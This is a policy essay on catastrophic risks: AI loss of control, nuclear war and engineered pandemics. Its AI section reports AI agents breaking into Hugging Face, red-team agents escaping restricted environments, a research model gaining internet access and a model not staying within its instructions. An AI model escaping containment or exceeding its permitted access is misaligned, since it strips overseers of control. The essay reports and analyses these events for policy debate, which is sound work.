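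Mengesha's main criticism is that the policies focus on prevention and neglect response. If a model copied itself beyond its developer's control, cloud companies, rival developers and governments would all have to act, and they might not have discussed beforehand who should do what. He proposes that each of them file its plans for such scenarios in advance in a public registry. Those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

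No company has much reason to build this capacity alone, since it would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit. Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments with games modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly pay enough to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold, and AI developers do not know theirs either.

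### How far voluntary restraint went in 2026

OpenAI voluntarily slowed its model development in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the decision to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, until 28 August according to its September statement *Path to Astra*. A few days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

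A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws and escaped from restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in internal tests.

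On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if security and alignment had not improved enough by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Mynavi News' Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of several dozen already transferred. It also reports that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make later models more capable.

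Companies sometimes stop without a legal order, even though OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays and an unreleased product earns nothing. The September repairs also closed real gaps. But each stop lasted only days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when conditions were good enough to resume. OpenAI acted after incidents had happened.

Slower training did not stop companies from releasing new products. Anthropic released two frontier models in November, shortly before announcing its delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Google released four between mid-October and mid-November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Outsiders also struggle to check companies' claims about their own safety work. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved the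 central team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), and the public has no good way to tell who is right.

### What the law requires and can enforce

American AI law has so far concentrated on disclosure. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains why many safety advocates began there. A few years ago, most politicians saw AI as another consumer technology, and nobody knew enough about the coming dangers to write detailed rules. Laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing seemed achievable and likely to be useful later.

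*United States*, a survey of the rules by the lawyer Tam, describes state laws on advanced AI. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California, while New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines of that size may persuade a company to file a report on time, but they are small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

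The European Union has stronger tools. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

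The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. In this respect it is more ambitious than California's law, which mainly requires documents and reports. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break no law.

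Congress is considering several binding bills but has passed none. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers, and only incidents outside structured tests. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

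Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post relaying *Politico*, adds that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The narrow conditions protect companies from arbitrary orders, but requiring the risk to be "imminent" might prevent officials from acting until very late.

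In his November essay, Amodei goes further, asking Congress for risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally, for mandatory testing, for independent evaluators with nearly the access of employees, and for safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. He also asks for a waiting period, which existing state laws do not require, of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each new model before its flaws could pass to the next.

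The November 2026 elections improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, to add audits of recursive self-improvement and leave stricter state laws in force. But any binding law still needs either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes.

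### Agreement between the United States and China

National laws slow only the companies within their reach. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the worst case, each 90-day wait would set American developers back a full 90 days while Chinese developers kept working, so two waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter because other research could continue, but the risk of losing the lead explains why proposals for slowing down usually include a plan for China.

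In September 2026 the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two governments are also supposed to share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

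Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed never to launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi only on the general need to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

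A channel for reporting AI incidents could help two countries respond to them. If an AI agent from one country attacked networks in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from mistaking the attack for an act of war. Shared testing methods would help both countries recognise the same dangers. Neither measure limits what anyone may build, so their effect on prevention is small so far.

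Instead of seeking an agreement, the United States can try to keep advanced chips out of China, which would lengthen the American lead and make it easier to slow down. Enforcement has been uneven. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. In November the department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Chip controls may allow more time for safety work, but they also strain the relationship that any treaty would depend on.

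### Proposals for a pause or a ban

Some politicians think slowing down is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause. A ban of this kind would work against both misuse and loss of control by keeping such systems from being built.

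Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. Supporters of a ban can answer that it makes little difference who builds a system first if nobody can control it. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The central disagreement is therefore whether careful engineering can solve the problem in time. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about today's safeguards than about what further research could achieve.

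An American ban without China would gain perhaps a year before Chinese developers matched today's most advanced systems. A treaty could gain more time if each side could detect cheating. Large training runs need big data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. But researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually become too loose. Governments would have to keep tightening it while companies and armies pressed for exceptions.

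### The case against extinction risk

The best sceptical argument is that AI is dangerous but could not plausibly kill everyone. People live in scattered places under very different conditions, so some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster. Extinction would require prevention, response and resilience to all fail, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one failure is not evidence for the rest. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that prevention can fail, but they came nowhere near causing a global disaster. Many extinction scenarios also rely on abilities that no system has yet demonstrated.

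This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but a less convincing argument that the risk is negligible, because a system that can defeat one defence is more likely to defeat the next. Humans could also permanently lose control without their survival being threatened.

People who doubt that AI could cause human extinction can still support monitoring AI agents, protecting model weights and reporting incidents, because these measures are also useful against ordinary cybercrime. A ban on the most powerful systems is much harder to justify unless the chance of an existential catastrophe is substantial.

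### The case against regulation

Opponents of regulation worry about who would hold the power to switch AI off. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that the essay discusses how to keep AI systems in line but neglects the officials who would control them. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that suit themselves, since they can afford the lawyers. Anthropic's draft bill gives this objection some support, because companies would pay the evaluators.

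Thresholds like those in the Kill Switch Act protect small firms by exempting them altogether. Clear grounds for a shutdown order and a right of appeal to the courts would limit abuse by officials. However, the more reasons a company has to contest an order, the longer a dangerous model may stay in use. Leaving the decision to the companies would also concentrate power, in the hands of a few executives.

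Delaying advanced AI may also cause deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Trump argues more broadly that regulation would destroy the technology's potential.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a 90-day pause delayed the whole benefit by 90 days, then by a rough calculation about 1.5 million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. That is one-twentieth of the total AI risk if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% is right, and less than a hundredth if the specialists' 3% is right. Ten such pauses would have to remove nearly half of the risk that the superforecasters estimate. The first few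 pauses are therefore much easier to defend than an indefinite series, at least for people who count only those now living.

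## What can be done about nuclear war?

Far fewer people can start a nuclear war than can misuse AI. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them Russian or American, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the Cold War peak of around 70,000, but some arsenals are growing again. China's has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

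### Four paths to nuclear war

A leader might start a nuclear war on purpose, or one might begin through some kind of failure. The main measures address different paths:

| Path | How it might happen | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation | A leader is losing a conventional war, or expects the enemy to strike first | Crisis communications, no-first-use pledges, arms control, non-proliferation | They do little to stop a leader who has already decided to attack |
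| False alarm | A sensor or computer reports an attack that isn't happening | Independent sensors, more decision time, an end to launch on warning, human control over launches | Waiting for certainty could cost a state some of its missiles |
| Accident | A bomber crashes, or a crew mishandles a warhead | Safer warhead design, fewer weapons on alert, failsafe reviews | Governments keep most of the evidence secret |
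| Unauthorised use | An officer, thief or hacker gets control of a weapon | Coded locks, two-person rules, failsafe reviews | A lock that stops a rogue officer can also delay a lawful order |

A nuclear accident can be mistaken for an attack. In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming sequence, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from exploding. If it had exploded, officers might well have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

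### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the signal, had to judge the warning and report it to his superiors, who would have passed it towards the Soviet leadership. He had no power to launch anything himself. Relations with Washington were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

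The system then reported four more launches. Petrov could not yet check them against ground radar, which would detect missiles only when they rose above the horizon, many minutes later. He doubted the reports because the satellite system was new and unreliable, and because an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles. Five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he later admitted he had been far from certain. The radars never detected any missiles. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

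One officer's judgement kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders who would have had only minutes to decide. Nobody can say that a more obedient officer would have caused a war by passing it on, because there were other safeguards, including the radars and the senior officers who would have had to recommend a launch.

Safeguards are better when they don't depend on who is on duty. In November 1979, a training exercise put a simulated Soviet attack on live American warning screens. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and called off the alert within minutes. Independent sensors made that check possible whoever was on shift.

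Failsafe reviews look for faults in warning systems before they cause a false alarm. After a test run on the live system caused a false warning in 1979, the US military built a separate site for tests. Seven months after that warning, a faulty computer chip produced more. A single repair is not enough, and reviews have to be repeated as the technology changes. Any government can carry out a review without a treaty, which makes this one of the easier measures to start. The drawback is that reviews are secret, so rivals and voters have to trust that they were thorough.

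### More time to decide

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15. Once officers have detected an attack, checked it and briefed the president, he may have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Both countries keep the option of launching on warning, which means firing their land-based missiles before incoming ones can destroy them in their silos.

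A government that gave up the option of launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack would retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its own territory. A sensor error alone could no longer start a war. The United States could still strike back because an enemy cannot reliably find its submarines at sea. Russia would give up more because it depends more on land-based missiles.

Defenders of launch on warning argue that it deters a surprise attack on missile silos, because the silos might be empty by the time the warheads arrived. This argument seems weak for the United States, because its submarines already make such an attack close to suicidal. Unlike most nuclear policies, ending launch on warning helps even if rivals don't believe the change is real, because it lowers a state's own risk of acting on a false alarm.

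A no-first-use pledge works only if rivals believe it. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If every state made that promise credibly, none would need to fire early for fear of losing its weapons, so a crisis would be less dangerous. But a leader can break the promise in minutes, and American allies might build their own bombs if they thought Washington would no longer use nuclear weapons to defend them. Scholars disagree about whether such a pledge would be desirable (Ruhl, 2023, *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*).

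Hotlines are less controversial. Moscow and Washington set one up in 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and Russia did at least agree to restore a high-level military dialogue, suspended since 2021, on the day their last arms treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

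### Human control as AI enters command systems

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement rules out a machine launching them by itself, but a person with full control over the decision could still act on false information from a machine. *How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network policy handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, gives two examples: AI could wrongly detect an incoming attack, or hackers could tamper with AI in nuclear systems. It also says that AI might become very good at recognising real attacks, which would reduce false alarms.

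Even a reliable AI system can cause problems, because people tend to trust a machine that is nearly always right. Petrov doubted his satellites partly because he knew how unreliable they were. An officer whose AI system has made no mistakes in ten years may find it much harder to overrule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use such systems, with stricter approval for riskier uses. It applies these rules to "nuclear-adjacent" systems as well as the launch decision itself. That seems right, since the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 both began in warning systems.

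### Nuclear winter and famine

If prevention fails, nuclear winter could kill far more people than the explosions. Sunlight would heat the soot from burning cities, making it rise into the stratosphere, where it could stay for years because no rain would wash it out. Harvests would fail in the colder, drier weather, and governments would probably ban food exports.

In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how soot from a nuclear war would affect food supplies. They modelled the climate effects of six quantities of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, and used the resulting weather to estimate crops and fish catches. In the smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, and about 250 million people starve. For larger wars, Kinninmont and colleagues give the study's headline figures as 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan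 and 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

These totals depend on trade and farming as well as the weather. The study assumes that countries stop trading food, and it leaves out some ways people might adapt, such as emergency foods that grow with little sunlight. The totals are estimates of how many might die if people coped badly, and better preparation could reduce the number of deaths.

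Researchers disagree most sharply about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. That depends on how many cities burn, how much flammable material they contain, how much of it becomes soot and how high the soot rises. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a burning city and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. This implied that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would have little effect on the climate. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and the simulation stopped too soon. A group at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, later found that the amount of soot reaching the stratosphere depends heavily on the density of the fuel.

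Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it further, which confirms one step of the theory. But the amounts were much smaller than in the war scenarios, and forests burn differently from concrete cities. Hiroshima had a firestorm in 1945 and Nagasaki did not, so the two attacks don't show how often a burning city would send up large amounts of soot.

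A 2025 assessment by the US National Academies found important gaps in knowledge at every stage, from the fires a nuclear war would start to its effects on the food supply. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly had voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, with France, Russia and the United Kingdom voting against. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, describes the panel's work as still in progress in November 2026.

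The panel could be worth far more than it costs. Better fire experiments and a survey of what modern cities contain might narrow an uncertainty that affects billions of lives. The results would also show how to divide spending between preventing a nuclear war and surviving one.

### Arms control after New START

The New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than half a century no treaty limits the two largest arsenals.

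New START had been weakening for years before it expired in 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits, so the expiry mostly ended that promise. Russia and the United States can now add stored warheads to their existing missiles, which is much faster than building new missiles.

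Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not accept, because he wants a treaty that includes China. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, as Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports.

James Scouras, a scholar of nuclear risk who reviewed Ruhl's guide, explains that forces large enough to deter one rival may be too small to deter two that attack together. The United States might therefore insist on matching Russia and China combined, while Russia insists on matching the United States. Each position makes sense on its own, but both can be satisfied only if China has no nuclear weapons. A treaty among the three would need a basis other than equality, such as limits on particular types of missile or a rule that the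 smallest arsenal may grow only to an agreed level.

Progress since February has been slight. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a new treaty should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won*, 2026). They promised future talks on making such a war less likely, but the declaration set no timetable and did not commit them to reducing any arsenal.

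Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the same sentence in 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits their statement with helping prepare the way for treaties in 1987 and 1991 that eliminated a whole class of missiles and cut long-range weapons. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the leaders of five nuclear powers, including Russia, repeated the sentence on 3 January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later. A set date for a first meeting of arms negotiators would be much better evidence of change than the new declaration.

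### Testing and the spread of weapons

A ban on nuclear tests makes it harder to develop new warheads. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, according to América TeVé's *ONU destaca negativa de potencias nucleares a ratificar prohibición de ensayos*, an Associated Press story in Spanish. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

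Governments have nevertheless mostly behaved as if the treaty were in force. They have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. That restraint is now in danger because the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny. One open test could easily lead to others by giving each government an excuse to test.

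Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, most countries promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty doesn't explain the whole difference, because some countries never wanted the weapons and others felt safe under American protection, but its inspections have made weapons programmes harder to hide.

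In May 2026 the review conference for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Negotiators had also dropped a direct call for Russia and the United States to start talks on replacing New START.

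Regional disputes had also prevented agreement at the 2015 and 2022 conferences. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes, even if they can't ignore them. This might help the next conference agree on a final document, but a country that has seen foreign aircraft bomb inspected nuclear sites will also judge the treaty by that experience. The treaty remains in force, but the greater danger to it is that members slowly lose confidence that the bargain still benefits them.

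### What Nunn-Lugar dismantled

Arms control can produce measurable results. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across four new countries that could barely pay their soldiers. US senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons.

By 2013, when Russia let its main agreement with the Nunn-Lugar programme lapse, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles, nearly 500 missile silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the warheads on their territory by the end of 1996.

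The programme cost roughly $400 million a year, or about $8 billion over two decades. That is just over $1 million per warhead, which overstates the cost because the money also paid for other work, such as destroying chemical weapons. The Congressional Budget Office projected in 2025 that maintaining and modernising American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, or about $8 billion a month, roughly what the entire programme cost.

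The Nunn-Lugar programme made less difference than its count of destroyed missiles and deactivated warheads suggests. Russia had to retire many of the missiles anyway, under the 1991 START treaty or because they were old. Crews removed the deactivated warheads from their missiles, but Russia could keep them in storage. Nobody measured how far the chance of war or theft fell. The strongest case for the programme is probably that Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up their nuclear weapons and that a great deal of dangerous material was better secured. The programme worked because Russia needed the money and was willing to let Americans into its weapons sites, and neither is true now.

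### Stable deterrence or abolition?

Supporters of deterrence want to keep nuclear weapons and make them safer. They point out that the great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, after two world wars in 31 years. They also cite Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in exchange for promises that Russia later broke. Moscow had kept operational control of those weapons, so Ukraine probably could not have used them to deter anyone, but other governments may still conclude that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous.

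The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Martin Hellman, an American engineer whose estimate Ruhl cites, put the chance of nuclear war at around 1% a year, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 10%. At 10% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945 would be about 0.02%, so that figure is almost certainly too high. At 1% the chance would be 44%, and at 0.1% it would be 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely with an annual risk of 0.1% as with one of 1%, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

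Supporters of abolition argue that deterrence has to work every time. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons that eliminating nuclear weapons entirely is the only guarantee against their use, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The treaty, in force since 2021, bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, and requires help for victims of their past use and testing. When the conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, the treaty had 75 member states and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

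South Africa, which chaired the conference, shows that a state can disarm. It is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, as its foreign minister says in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). But unlike Russia, China and the United States, it had only six finished bombs and no nuclear-armed enemy, and its government was about to hand over power. Members of the ban treaty hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons and landmines. That may happen over several decades, but there is little sign so far that the treaty has affected nuclear-armed governments.

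The dispute over deterrence also depends on how many people a nuclear winter would kill. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If an all-out war between Russia and the United States would kill 5 billion, deterrence saves lives on average only if it prevents more than 70 wars the size of the Second World War for each nuclear war it allows. If there were no nuclear winter and the death toll were about 350 million, it would have to prevent more than five. Defenders of deterrence can object that nuclear war would still be possible in a disarmed world. Governments would still know how to build the weapons, and two great powers at war might race to rebuild them first. Abolition would therefore need inspectors who could detect that race early and a credible plan for stopping it.

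## What can be done about engineered and natural pandemics?

Most people who die in a pandemic over the next few decades will probably die in a natural one. COVID-19 killed perhaps 20 million people. If a natural pandemic that deadly comes once every 50 years, that averages 400,000 deaths a year. Experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. At that rate, human-caused epidemics would have to kill about 130 million people each, on average, to match the natural toll.

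Engineered pandemics pose a greater risk of extinction than natural ones. Humans have survived natural diseases for some 300,000 years, which by the rule of three puts the chance of extinction from them at no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.1% a century. Air travel and crowded cities make the past a weaker guide to the present. But natural selection favours strains that spread, whether or not they kill, so a disease that wipes out its hosts is very unlikely to evolve. Somebody who built a pathogen as a weapon could aim for extinction, and there is no comparable record from which to estimate an upper limit on their chance of success.

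These are the main points at which people can interrupt a pandemic:

| Stage | Measures | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers create or handle a dangerous pathogen | Rules on risky experiments | Governments, funders, universities |
| Somebody tries to make a weapon | Synthesis screening, safeguards in AI models, verification of the weapons ban | DNA suppliers, AI developers, governments |
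| The first people fall ill | Wastewater monitoring and sequencing | Health agencies |
| The disease spreads | Protective equipment, cleaner indoor air | Employers, building owners, governments |
| The pandemic is global | Fast vaccines, sharing of samples | Drug companies, funders, governments |

Research rules, screening and AI safeguards help only against human-caused pandemics. Everything from wastewater monitoring onwards also works against natural ones.

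### Rules on dangerous research

Some virologists alter pathogens to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. They hope to recognise those changes in nature and prepare in time to prevent a pandemic, but an altered virus could escape and cause one.

Pathogens have escaped before. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed bad meat, but investigators later found that the cases lay along a line downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Many virologists also suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial started the 1977 influenza pandemic, because the virus was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed.

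In July 2026 the White House ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (work that makes a biological agent more dangerous) and for some research abroad. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that researchers may still design new agents on a computer, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", but that the restrictions apply once they plan to make one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government will fund.

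Such rules are easy to write, and their main drawback is that they prevent some useful research. Nobody has measured how much they reduce risk. Funding rules also don't bind privately funded laboratories or most foreign ones, so they work best where scientists already agree that an experiment isn't worth doing, as many do about creating mirror life.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the physical DNA or RNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

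Many DNA suppliers already screen orders voluntarily under a shared protocol. Gammack, who works in the industry, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A supplier that skips the checks can win those customers, so responsible companies want government regulation. In June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

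On 5 November 2026, the White House tightened DNA screening rules, but only for federally funded research. Since 2024 the government had told federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, describes the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers will need certification, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test their screening by trying to get past it. They must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five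 years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its main weakness is that it does not cover companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives experts' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary checks to verified ones but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the machine rules apply only to new models and that pathogens can be modified in other ways. She called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

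Only Congress can extend the duty to every American supplier. Senator Tom Cotton's bill would direct the Commerce Department to do so (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Both lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will have to start again in the next one.

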